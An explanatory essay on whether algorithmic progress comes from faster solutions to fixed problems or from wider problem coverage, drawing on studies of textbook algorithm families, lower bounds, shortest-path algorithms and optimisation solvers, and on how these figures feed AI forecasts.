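# Does algorithmic progress come from faster solutions to fixed problems or from wider problem coverage?

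## Two ways in which algorithms can improve

An algorithm is a finite list of unambiguous steps that a computer follows to turn an input into the right output. Algorithmic progress is the improvement of algorithms over time. Two algorithms for the same task can differ enormously in how much work they take, and switching from a poor one to a good one often saves more time than buying a new machine. Researchers also write algorithms for tasks that no computer could handle before. This is progress too, but there is no earlier running time to compare against, and most existing measurements leave it out.

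In computer science, a problem is a precisely stated general task, such as putting a list of names in alphabetical order. One particular list is an instance of the problem. An algorithm has to work on every instance, so computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its work grows with the size of the instance, n (here, the number of names). All the known algorithms for one problem make up a problem family. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced 113 such families through textbooks and research papers. Its family for sorting by comparison has 18 algorithms, and two of them, bubble sort and merge sort, can introduce most of the vocabulary.

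### Sorting a list of names

Bubble sort goes through the list from the start, compares each name with the next one, and swaps the two if they are in the wrong order. The first pass moves the alphabetically last name to the end, the second moves the next-to-last name to the position just before it, and so on. In the worst case, this takes (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons.

Merge sort, which John von Neumann invented in 1945, repeatedly halves the list until only single names remain, then merges the pieces in pairs. Merging two sorted pieces is quick because the next name in order is always at the front of one of them. Each round of merging handles every name once, and there are about log₂ n rounds, the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1. The total is therefore at most n log₂ n comparisons, according to lecture slides from Princeton University.

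| Comparisons needed in the worst case | 1,000 names | 1,000,000 names |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, n(n − 1)/2 | 499,500 | 499,999,500,000 |
| Merge sort, at most n log₂ n | 9,966 | 19,931,569 |
| Least possible for any method that works by comparison | 8,530 | 18,488,885 |

Merge sort is 50 times better on the short list and 25,000 times better on the long one. The Princeton slides convert counts like these into waiting times, using insertion sort, another method whose work grows with the square of n. On a laptop that makes 100 million comparisons a second, insertion sort takes 2.8 hours to sort a million items and merge sort takes one second. For a billion items, insertion sort takes a week on a supercomputer ten thousand times as fast, while merge sort takes 18 minutes on the laptop.

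Asymptotic complexity, the usual shorthand for this behaviour, describes how the number of steps grows with n and ignores everything else. Sherry and Thompson give the example of a sort that takes ½(n² + n) steps. For large n the n² term is much larger than the n term, and by convention the ½ is dropped too, which leaves O(n²). Merge sort is O(n log n). The ½ is a constant factor, a fixed multiplier on the step count. Constant factors cannot change which of these two methods is faster on a long enough list, but real lists are finite, and when two methods grow at similar rates, constant factors can determine which is faster. Java sorts plain numbers with quicksort, which is also O(n log n) in typical use, partly because its constants are better than merge sort's, according to the University of Washington's *Asymptotic Bounds on Comparison Sorts* (2020). For objects, Java uses merge sort, which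 leaves equal items in their original order.

The last row of the table comes from counting the possible orders of a list. A list of n different names can arrive in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the algorithm has to tell all of them apart. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can separate at most 2ᵏ orders, and k must be at least log₂(n!). Course notes from Worcester Polytechnic Institute show that this quantity also grows as n log n. No future comparison-based method can improve on merge sort's guarantee by more than about 14% at a thousand names, or 7% at a million.

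Further gains have to come from changing the problem. If the items are whole numbers from a small range, counting sort can tally how often each value occurs instead of comparing items, and it finishes in a number of steps proportional to n. Sherry and Thompson place such methods in a separate family because their textbooks do, and they note that splitting off special cases could create endless families. So whether an algorithm counts as a faster solution to an old problem or a first solution to a new one depends partly on how problems are classified.

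### Speedup and coverage

Replacing bubble sort with merge sort is a speedup. Merge sort solves the same problem and gives the same answers in fewer steps, and the gain is the ratio of the two step counts. Coverage is the set of problems for which a usable algorithm exists. It widens when someone poses and solves a new problem, and also when a problem that was impractical to solve becomes feasible.

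That last case is hard to classify because it is also a speedup. It typically occurs when a polynomial method, whose number of steps grows like n² or n³, replaces an exponential one, where each additional unit of input multiplies the work. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, likens exponential work to guessing the combination of a lock. One dial with ten digits is easy and four dials are tedious, but fifty are practically impossible. Faster hardware barely helps, because a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only three more dials in the same time.

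Suppose the input has 100 items. A method that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps would run for about 40 billion years on a machine that does a trillion steps a second. A method that takes 100³ steps, or one million, would finish in a hundredth of a second on the laptop above. Sherry and Thompson give the example of designing an optimal search tree, a branching index that keeps the average look-up as short as possible. The naive approach takes exponential time, and they credit Donald Knuth with a polynomial method in 1971.

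Knuth's method is another speedup in the history of that family, but it is also the first usable method for anyone with 100 items to index. The ratio between the two step counts above is about 10²⁴, but it measures the time saved on a computation that nobody would have started. Changes like this count as both faster solutions and wider coverage, and a tally that counts them as only one will bias the comparison.

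### Better machines and wider use

Neither kind of progress includes gains from hardware. To isolate the algorithm's contribution, researchers count steps or time the old and new methods on the same machine. A computer twice as fast halves the running time of both bubble sort and merge sort, so the ratio between them stays the same. In practice, hardware and algorithmic gains are harder to separate, because faster machines with more memory encourage people to sort longer lists, where the same algorithmic improvement gives a larger speedup.

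Adoption spreads a known method to more users without adding a new algorithm, so it differs from both kinds of improvement. Sedgewick and Wayne's *Mergesort* lists Java, Perl, C++, Python and the Firefox browser among the systems that have merge sort built in. A programmer who replaces a home-made bubble sort with one of these routines may get the full 25,000-fold speedup on a million names, decades after von Neumann invented merge sort. Adoption can matter more to users than anything published in the same year.

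An algorithm can also be published without being adopted. Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation of the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), or of its successors. These algorithms have excellent asymptotic complexity, but their constant factors are so large that they are generally impractical. A history based on publication dates can therefore credit users with gains they received much later or not at all.

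### Why the distinction matters to forecasts

A speedup on a fixed task is easy to convert into computing power. If a new method needs a third of the steps, one machine can do the work of three. People who forecast AI rely heavily on this conversion. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, they choose a level of capability and estimate the factor by which better software has cut the computation needed to train a model to that level. They multiply this factor, the compute efficiency gain, by the computation actually used to get "effective compute". Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the yearly chance that somebody trains a transformative AI system. It starts from budgets and hardware prices, then scales the result up for algorithmic progress in the same way.

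For example, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured a 25-fold fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition between 2012 and 2018. The computation used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold over the same years. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. This approach appeals to forecasters because they can treat algorithmic progress as one more growth rate and extrapolate it alongside the others.

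Researchers often infer algorithmic progress rather than observe it directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual estimate as a residual, the rise in capability that growth in training computation does not explain, and compares it to how economists estimate productivity. This residual also includes the effects of anything else that has changed. Better training data may account for most of the measured gain, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives its author's view rather than that of Epoch AI as a whole.

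Even on one fixed task, the measured improvement can depend on the size of the problem. With half a million comparisons, bubble sort can sort 1,000 names and merge sort about 33,000. Bubble sort needs 50 times as many comparisons as merge sort for the shorter list, and roughly 1,100 times as many for the longer one. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that in AI, scaling 2020's algorithms up to match 2024's performance need not give the same factor as scaling 2024's down to match 2020's. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) did find much larger efficiency gains for large training runs than for small ones. If that holds generally, some of the smooth exponential growth that forecasts attribute to algorithms results from growing compute budgets, and would slow if their growth slowed.

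Wider coverage is even harder to express as a speedup. A speedup is a ratio between two methods for the same problem, and a problem solved for the first time has only one. Hernandez and Brown's measurement starts with AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 recognised images more accurately than any earlier system. They tracked how much less computation later systems needed to match that accuracy, so their figure excludes the advance made by AlexNet itself. They argue that new capabilities of this kind are probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe. They support this with rough examples rather than a measurement, because nobody had scaled the older systems up far enough to make one.

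Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, expected the opposite error, that well-defined measures would overstate the progress people care about. Whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than what is not, especially when developers use the measure to guide their work. Her example is speech recognition, where accuracy under set conditions is much easier to track than the range of conditions under which the software works well. She and Hernandez and Brown can both be right about their own cases. Breadth may improve more slowly than benchmark performance in one field and much faster in another, and a forecaster cannot tell which is happening from the speedup figure alone.

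Multiplying speedups from different problems is a cruder mistake. Suppose sorting becomes ten times faster one year, route-finding the next, and matrix multiplication the year after. The product of the three speedups is a thousand, but a program that uses all three routines becomes at most ten times faster.

Fixed tasks also have limited room for improvement. Merge sort already uses close to the mathematical minimum number of comparisons. AI benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed set of questions, have a maximum score, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most of them saturate within years or even months of their introduction. According to Hernandez and Brown, AI systems took 15 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, 7 years on the photographs of ImageNet, and 9 months on GLUE, a set of language tasks. A trend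 fitted to any one of these benchmarks flattens as scores approach the maximum, even though researchers may be adding new tasks faster than ever.

### How the question arose

Around 2010, several writers began to claim that algorithms improve about as fast as hardware. That year, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors, though Sherry and Thompson point out that the supporting data covered only linear solvers. Grace estimated that gains from algorithms in her six areas were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. The economist Robin Hanson thought the match was too close to be a coincidence and guessed that better hardware leads to better algorithms by letting researchers try more ideas.

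Some readers doubted that the two rates were comparable. Sophisticated algorithms tend to have large constant factors, so they are faster only on large inputs, and today's methods might be no improvement on the problems people were solving twenty years earlier. On this view, programmers adopted the newer algorithms because they had moved on to different problems.

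## Speedups on textbook problems since the 1940s

Both sides of that argument had only a handful of examples. Sherry and Thompson collected a broader sample. They used the syllabuses of 20 leading computer science departments to identify 11 widely taught subfields, from cryptography to robotics. For each subfield, they picked one influential textbook per decade since the 1960s. Young fields such as bioinformatics had no early textbooks, so the total was 57. They took the list of problems from the books' chapter headings and indexes, and the algorithms from more than 1,137 research papers. To exclude classroom exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, they kept only problems that at least one research paper had addressed.

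The 113 families contain about eight algorithms each, but only 276 algorithms in total were either the first in their family or an improvement on the best one before them. Excluding the first algorithm in each family, that is an average of 1.44 improvements per family.

An algorithm counts as an improvement only if it gives exact answers and lowers the family's worst-case asymptotic complexity. Programmers would also call it progress to halve the constant factor, use less memory, run on several processors at once or run faster on typical inputs, but none of these count. Quicksort's worst case grows with n², so on this measure it is no better than bubble sort.

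### One family in numbers

The maximum subarray problem is a convenient example for measuring speedups. Given a list of numbers, some of them negative, the task is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6, 1, the answer is 4, −1, 2, which adds up to 5.

Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 and solved it by brute force. His method tries every start and end point, adds up the numbers in between, and keeps the largest total. A list of n numbers has about n²/2 stretches, and adding one up takes up to n steps, so the work grows as n³. Grenander soon reduced this to n², which a running total can achieve because each stretch differs from the next longer one by a single number. Michael Shamos reached n log n by dividing the list into smaller pieces, much as merge sort does.

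Kadane's algorithm of 1982 needs only one pass. For each position, it computes the largest sum of any stretch that ends there, which is the larger of the number itself and the number plus the previous position's result. In the example, these sums are 3, −2, 4, 3, 5, −1 and 1, and the largest, 5, is the answer.

Sherry and Thompson define the speedup from algorithm i to algorithm j as a ratio of step counts at a chosen input size n. They then spread it over t years:

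speedup = operationsᵢ(n) / operationsⱼ(n)

yearly rate = speedup^(1/t) − 1

For a list of a million numbers, with constant factors left out, the history looks like this:

| Method | Growth | Steps | Time at 100 million steps a second | Speedup over the previous method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | n³ | 10¹⁸ | 317 years | |
| Grenander's second method | n² | 10¹² | 2.8 hours | 1,000,000 |
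| Shamos | n log n | 2 × 10⁷ | 0.2 seconds | 50,000 |
| Kadane | n | 10⁶ | 0.01 seconds | 20 |

The total speedup is 10¹², but the yearly rate depends heavily on t, the number of years it is averaged over. The rate is about 25,000 percent over the five years from 1977 to 1982, and 93 percent over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, where Sherry and Thompson's data end. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same research group, counts t from the first algorithm in the family. The 42-year window is also fairer for a comparison with hardware. For very old problems, Sherry and Thompson count from 1940, because otherwise any method from ancient Greece would have an average rate close to zero.

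Any method for this problem has to read all n numbers, so no algorithm can beat Kadane's by more than a constant factor, and the family has not improved since 1982. Each year added to the window therefore lowers the family's average yearly rate of improvement, which falls to 76 percent by 2026. Processors improved a little every year for decades, whereas an algorithm family makes a few large jumps and then stops. A yearly rate makes the two comparable, but it wrongly implies that the algorithms improved steadily.

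### How much the families improved

Sherry and Thompson calculated rates for 110 of the families. For the other three, the formulas for the old and new algorithms were too different to compare. For hardware, they used scores from 1978 to 2017 on SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed.

| Input size n | Share of families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
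| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large inputs, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. The rest fell in between. The median rate, 15 percent a year, therefore comes from a family just above the stagnant group and would be a poor forecast for most families.

Input size matters as much as the choice of family. In nearest-neighbour search, which looks for the stored point closest to a given one, the total speedup is 15-fold for 100 points and about 4 million-fold for 100 million points. In the median family, algorithmic gains exceed hardware gains only when the input size reaches 1.06 trillion. On inputs of a thousand items, hardware improved faster than algorithms in 82 percent of families. These results partly support the sceptics of the early 2010s.

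The top 14 percent are mostly families that went from exponential to polynomial time. Their rates are hard to take literally because, at n = 1,000, replacing a method that takes 2ⁿ steps with one that takes n³ is a speedup of about 10²⁹². As with Knuth's search trees, such a rate mainly shows that the problem became feasible.

Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential method to a faster one as zero improvement, because both are still too slow to be practical at the sizes they consider. This is reasonable for a thousand items, but it leaves out gains on small inputs. Going from 2²ⁿ steps to 2ⁿ at n = 30 cuts the running time on the laptop above from 365 years to 11 seconds.

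### The check on constant factors

All these rates are calculated as if constant factors stay the same from one algorithm to the next. If better asymptotic complexity usually came with larger constants, the rates would be too high. Only 11 percent of the papers report how many steps their algorithm takes, so Sherry and Thompson counted the steps themselves, mostly from the pseudocode (an informal outline of the program) in the original papers. Counting sort, for instance, has four loops that each run through the data once, so it takes 4n steps. They obtained counts for the first and last algorithms in 65 percent of the families.

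Including constants barely changed the speedups. In the families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants even shrank by 28 percent on average.

For the maximum subarray problem, brute force makes about n³/6 additions, while Kadane's method takes 3n steps, one addition and two comparisons per number. Including these constant factors reduces the speedup for a million numbers from 10¹² to 6 × 10¹⁰, but it lowers the yearly rate of improvement through 2019 only from 93 to 80 percent.

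The check is weakest for complicated algorithms, which are the most likely to have large constants and whose steps are the hardest to count. Fast matrix multiplication is the main example, and Sherry and Thompson concede that their result may not hold for such cases. They also compare only the first algorithm in each family with the last. In a family that has gained a factor of a billion since the 1950s, this comparison gives little evidence about whether the newest algorithm is any faster in practice than the one just before it.

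### Why progress slowed after the 1970s

In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the families that already existed, and the share has fallen since. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some families may have reached their mathematical limit, that the easy discoveries may be gone, or that researchers may have turned to approximate methods. They add that the turn to approximate methods could equally be a result of the slowdown.

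In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, a master's thesis that Thompson supervised, Liu (2021) tested the first explanation. A lower bound is a proven minimum number of steps that any algorithm for a problem needs. For example, sorting by comparison takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons. Once the best known algorithm's step count grows at the same rate as the lower bound, only the constant factor can still improve.

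Matrix chain multiplication is the problem of finding the order of multiplying n matrices that takes the fewest scalar multiplications. For matrices of sizes 6 × 5, 5 × 8 and 8 × 4, starting with the first two takes 432 multiplications, while starting with the last two takes 280. Checking every order takes exponential time. Godbole published a method that takes n³ time in 1973, and Hu and Shing found an n log n method in the early 1980s. Two proofs in the 1990s gave a lower bound that also grows as n log n.

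Liu looked up the best lower bound for each of the 113 families and found that 64 percent were already optimal in this sense. In another 15 percent, the remaining gap was smaller than a factor of n. Only four families still had room for a speedup as large as going from exponential to polynomial time.

Later work gives two figures for the optimal share. Rome, Lynch and colleagues repeat the 64 percent figure in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025). Li and colleagues put the share at around half, citing both the thesis and a 2023 working paper by Liu and others. They do not explain the difference, but the thesis's treatment of very hard problems may account for it.

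Liu counts a problem as optimal if it is NP-hard, which means a polynomial method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Even if they are right, one exponential method can be much faster than another, as in the example with 30 items. The thesis has 22 families with exponential upper and lower bounds. If these are not counted as optimal, 50 to 55 of the 113 families are optimal, or 44 to 49 percent.

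On either figure, the lack of room for improvement explains only part of the slowdown. According to Liu, 7 percent of all families improved in the 2010s. If between half and two-thirds had no room left to improve, that is between a seventh and a fifth of the families that still had room. In the 1970s a third of all families improved, so the share among those with room to improve was at least a third. Progress therefore also slowed on problems where better algorithms may still exist, which fits the idea that the easier discoveries came first.

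Liu also warns that problems in textbooks are unusually well studied. Less familiar problems may be much further from their limits.

### How firm the limits are

Many of the lower bounds in the thesis are trivial, reflecting only the time it takes to read the input. Kadane's method for maximum subarray matches this bound, but the fastest known algorithms for matrix multiplication do not, and nobody knows whether faster algorithms or proofs of higher lower bounds will close the gap.

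Another 15 percent of the bounds are conditional on P ≠ NP or on a stronger conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that a logical formula is true. Roughly, SETH is the conjecture that no method is substantially faster in general than trying all 2ⁿ combinations.

The limit for sequence alignment depends on SETH. The problem is to find the fewest single-letter edits that turn one string into another, and biologists use it to compare DNA. An n² algorithm has existed since 1968. In 2015 two teams proved that a substantially faster one would contradict SETH, so Liu lists the family as optimal. All the lower bounds in her data from after the 2000s are conditional in this way.

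Two similar conjectures failed in 2026. They concerned 3SUM, which asks for three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), which asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network. 3SUM has a simple n² algorithm, and APSP has an n³ algorithm. Theorists widely believed that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used both beliefs to derive limits for other problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) solves 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) steps and APSP in O(n^2.9995), for whole numbers that are not too large.

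*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reprints a note from two years earlier on why people had believed in these limits. Much of the evidence was that many researchers had tried to do better and failed. For each problem, some 15 to 20 others were also known to have faster algorithms if and only if it did. P ≠ NP has stronger support, because a polynomial algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP, an enormous class. Liu's tally did not use either of the failed conjectures, but a limit that depends on an unproved conjecture is less certain than one like the bound for sorting, which follows from a counting argument.

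The new algorithms make almost no difference to users. At n = 1 million, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1 percent of the steps, before counting any increase in the constant factor. Halving the number of steps would require an input size of about 10³⁷⁶. AI systems have set records with even smaller margins. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists a method for multiplying integers that improves on n log n by a factor of (log n)^(1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵).

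Each of these is an improvement by Sherry and Thompson's definition, just as Grenander's million-fold speedup was. The share of families that improve in a decade therefore measures research activity more than benefit to users, and a burst of new records in the 2020s would not by itself mean that software had become faster.

### Memory and parallel processors

Memory can also limit an algorithm. Rome and colleagues repeated Sherry and Thompson's analysis for the working memory that algorithms need on top of their input and output. They split some ambiguous families, bringing the total to 118, and examined more than 800 algorithms. Only 14 percent of the original papers discussed memory use, so the team had to derive most of the figures.

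Nearly 80 percent of the families have never improved in memory use. Often there was little to gain, since 84 percent need working memory that grows no faster than the input. Where researchers did find improvements, memory needs fell faster than access to DRAM, a computer's main memory, sped up. DRAM access has sped up by only about 3 percent a year since 2000.

For some problems, memory limits the input size well before running time does. Rome and colleagues calculate that a method whose memory use grows as n² fills 32 gigabytes at an input size of 64,000. If the method also takes n² steps, the laptop above would process that input in 41 seconds. A tenfold speedup would cut this to about four seconds but would not allow a larger input.

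In 17 percent of the families, no single algorithm is best, because the fastest one needs more memory than a slower one. That share has risen by 1.79 percentage points per decade. Maximum subarray was briefly one of these families. Shamos's 1978 method was faster than Grenander's but used slightly more memory. Kadane's method was then faster than both and didn't need the extra memory. When such a trade-off persists, the speedup alone overstates the gain for anyone short of memory.

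Parallel algorithms divide the work among several processors. To add up a million numbers, one processor needs 999,999 additions in a row. With enough processors, a computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. It still does 999,999 additions in total. Sherry and Thompson leave out parallel algorithms because these methods give the answer sooner without reducing the total work.

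Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones, and that most parallel algorithms do not lower the complexity. In Li and colleagues' summary of the thesis, over half of the problems have at least one parallel algorithm. Typical speedups range from 10- or 100-fold on a personal computer to about a million-fold on a supercomputer. Progress on exact sequential algorithms peaked in the 1970s and progress on parallel ones in the 1980s, while work on approximation is still growing. Some of the slowdown in Sherry and Thompson's data may therefore reflect researchers shifting their effort to methods that the data exclude.

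A parallel algorithm greatly helps a user with a thousand idle processors, but a user who pays for each processor by the hour saves time and no money. Forecasts that convert algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of computing power should exclude speedups from parallelism, because the extra processors are already counted as hardware.

### Recent speedups: shortest paths

The most prominent recent speedup on a textbook problem is for finding the shortest routes from one starting point to every other point in a network. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm works outwards from the start, keeping a list of points it has reached but not finished with. It repeatedly takes the listed point nearest the start and checks whether the links from that point offer a shorter route to its neighbours. With data structures from the 1980s, the algorithm takes O(m + n log n) steps for n points and m links.

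The log n comes from repeatedly finding the nearest point, which amounts to sorting all the points by distance. No algorithm that works this way can be faster than sorting, and researchers had been unable to get past this "sorting barrier" for forty years (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

However, the problem requires only the distances, and the sorted order is a by-product. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids producing this order. It takes O(m log^(2/3) n) steps and also works on networks with one-way links.

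The new method borrows from the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeatedly updates the distances along the links without finding the nearest point. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, where one of the authors works, the method combines Bellman–Ford with Dijkstra's algorithm to shrink the list of unfinished points. It also adds and removes points in groups, which avoids spending log n time on each one separately. The paper won a best paper award at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Dijkstra's algorithm remains optimal for anyone who needs the points in order of distance, as Haeupler and others proved in 2024.

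Several faster algorithms followed within two years. *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) lowered the bound for one-way networks to O(m √log n), provided there are slightly more links than points. For networks where every link runs both ways, a randomised method had already broken the barrier in 2023. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) improved on that method by replacing many small Dijkstra searches with one Bellman–Ford search from an artificial starting point. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, November 2026) reached an expected time of O(m + n log log log n). The triple logarithm is only about 2.3 for a billion points, so this is very close to the time needed to read the network.

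The possible gains at practical sizes are small. For a million points, log n is about 20 and log^(2/3) n is about 7.4, so if the two algorithms had equal constant factors, the 2025 algorithm could be at most 2.7 times as fast as Dijkstra's, even on a network with few links.

*Implementation and Brief Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm* (2025) timed three versions of the new method against a standard version of Dijkstra's algorithm. Dijkstra's was faster in every test, often by a factor of three to four. The version that keeps the theoretical guarantee is predicted to overtake Dijkstra's only on networks with more than 10⁶⁷ points, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. The threshold is so high because the new method's theoretical advantage grows only with the cube root of log n, where n is the number of points. That cube root reaches about 6 at 10⁶⁷ points,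 so a constant factor six times as large as Dijkstra's cancels the gain on any network that a computer could store.

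## Larger inputs and newly solvable cases

Another way to judge a speedup is by how much larger an input it lets a user process in the same time. The laptop from the earlier examples runs a trillion steps (10¹²) in 2.8 hours. In that time, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps can handle at most 39 items, since log₂(10¹²) = 39.9. A method that needs n³ steps can handle 10,000, the cube root of a trillion. A method that needs n log₂ n steps can handle 28.8 billion, a figure found by trial and error because there is no simple formula for it.

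| Steps needed | Largest n with 10¹² steps | Largest n with 10¹⁵ steps | Gain from the faster machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 49 | 10 more items |
| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times as many |
| n log₂ n | 28.8 billion | 22.5 trillion | 783 times as many |

A machine a thousand times as fast lets the exponential method handle ten more items. Switching to the n³ method on the old machine raises the limit from 39 items to 10,000. The exponential method would need a machine about 10¹⁸ times as fast to handle even 100 items.

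A better algorithm has the same weak effect if it only lowers the constant factor. If a program became a thousand times faster on every input but its steps still grew as 2ⁿ, its limit would also rise from 39 items to 49. The limit rises a lot only when the number of steps grows more slowly with n, though that growth can still be exponential. A method that takes 1.1ⁿ steps can handle 289 items within the original budget. Sherry and Thompson count a change from 2ⁿ to 1.1ⁿ as no improvement, so their data can leave out a large part of the progress in solvers, which are general programs for broad classes of problems. Researchers have kept old versions of several solvers and can compare them with new ones on the same inputs.

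### Linear programs

Solving a linear program means finding the best values for some quantities when the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. Suppose a bakery earns $5 on a cake and $4 on a pie. A cake takes 6 eggs and 1 pound of butter, a pie takes 4 eggs and 2 pounds, and the bakery has 24 eggs and 6 pounds of butter. If it can sell half a pie, the best plan is 3 cakes and 1½ pies, which earns $21.

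George Dantzig's 1947 simplex method treats the possible plans as a shape with corners. It moves from one corner to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. An early test, a diet problem with 77 variables, took 120 person-days by hand, according to *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012).

The 2010 report to the US president, *Designing a Digital Future*, supported its claim about algorithms with a production-planning model from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel. Solving the model would have taken 82 years in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 to better algorithms.

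The 82-year figure appears to be an extrapolation. Robert Bixby's slides *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015) describe a production-planning model with 1,584,000 variables, which he ran on three versions of the commercial solver CPLEX. On the same 2-gigahertz computer, the 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. The 2003 version was therefore about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years. Bixby measured the algorithmic speedup, but the total speedup assumes that a 1988 computer could have run the model at all.

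All three versions used Dantzig's original form of the simplex method, so the whole gain came from implementing it better. Grace thought Grötschel had very likely chosen this example to show a large speedup. In Bixby's tests on many linear programs, the algorithmic gain from 1988 to 2004 averaged a factor of 3,300, a thirteenth of the gain in Grötschel's example. Machines became 1,600 times as fast over the same period.

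Asymptotic complexity is a poor guide to this history. The simplex method can take exponential time in the worst case. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method always finishes in polynomial time. But no implementation of it has performed well in practice, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), and people who replaced it with a version of simplex got far better results despite losing the guarantee. A count of asymptotic improvements would include Khachiyan's method and leave out the 43,500-fold speedup. Narendra Karmarkar's polynomial method of 1984 was practical, and its descendants, known as barrier methods, now often beat simplex on large models.

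Progress was much slower after that. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from about 2001 with those from about 2020 on one modern computer, using the fastest solver of each generation for each instance. Linear programming solvers became about 9 times faster, while hardware became about 20 times faster. Both generations solved 56 of the 60 test instances within a day, and the old solvers could finish the rest given enough time and memory. So the progress on linear programs since 2001 has been almost entirely speedup.

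The exceptions are huge models. In 2008, no solver could handle one with 29 million variables. A year later CPLEX solved it in 139 days, and within a decade better software and a much larger machine had cut the time to 16.5 hours. Koch and colleagues describe this as "infinite progress in the first year" followed by a 200-fold speedup.

### Integer programs

The bakery probably can't sell half a pie. Requiring whole numbers turns its problem into an integer program, or a mixed-integer program if only some quantities must be whole. These problems are NP-hard in general. Rounding the earlier answer down to 3 cakes and 1 pie earns $19, but the best whole-number plan is 4 cakes and no pies, which earns $20.

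Solvers find such plans by a method called branch and bound:

1. Ignore the whole-number rule. The best plan has 1½ pies and earns $21, so no whole-number plan can earn more than that.
2. Split the problem into two branches, one with at least 2 pies and one with at most 1. The first earns at most $18. The second earns up to $20.67, with 3⅓ cakes.
3. Split the second branch again. With at most 3 cakes it earns $19, and with at least 4 it earns $20.
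4. Stop, because no remaining branch can beat $20.

The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and most of the progress has come from avoiding branches. For example, solvers add "cutting planes", constraints that exclude fractional plans but no whole-number ones. In the most extreme case Koch and colleagues list, the number of subproblems fell from 28,354 to one, and the time fell from 32 hours to 2.7 seconds. Faster hardware accounts for a factor of about 20 of that speedup.

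In late 2007, Bixby ran every version of CPLEX since 1991 on nearly 1,900 models from industry and universities, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds (just over eight hours) per run. He multiplied the geometric mean speedups from each version to the next and got a total speedup of more than 29,000 times. His 2015 slides include later gains from Gurobi, a rival solver, which bring the total to 1.1 million times, or a factor of 1.8 a year.

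Koch and colleagues summarise a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions by Andrea Lodi, who found an average speedup of only 68-fold on 1,734 models. He also found that, within 30,000 seconds, the old version could solve 15 percent of 1,852 models and the new one 67 percent.

Much of the gap between 68 and 29,000 probably comes from the treatment of unsolved models. Bixby left a model out of a comparison if neither version solved it. Suppose half the models are easy and half are hard. Version 2 is ten times as fast as version 1 on the easy models, but neither solves the hard ones, so the measured speedup is 10. Version 3 is no faster than version 2 on the easy models but solves the hard ones in a tenth of the time limit, so the measured speedup is the geometric mean of 1 and 10, about 3.2. Multiplying the two speedups gives 32, but comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives 10 on every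 model.

The time limit biases both figures in the other direction. A model that would have taken the old version a year to solve is still recorded as taking 30,000 seconds. Hernandez and Brown point out that this makes early solvers look better than they were. They also note that Bixby was chief executive of Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. Calculating the true average would require running the old version to the end on every model, which could take impractically long.

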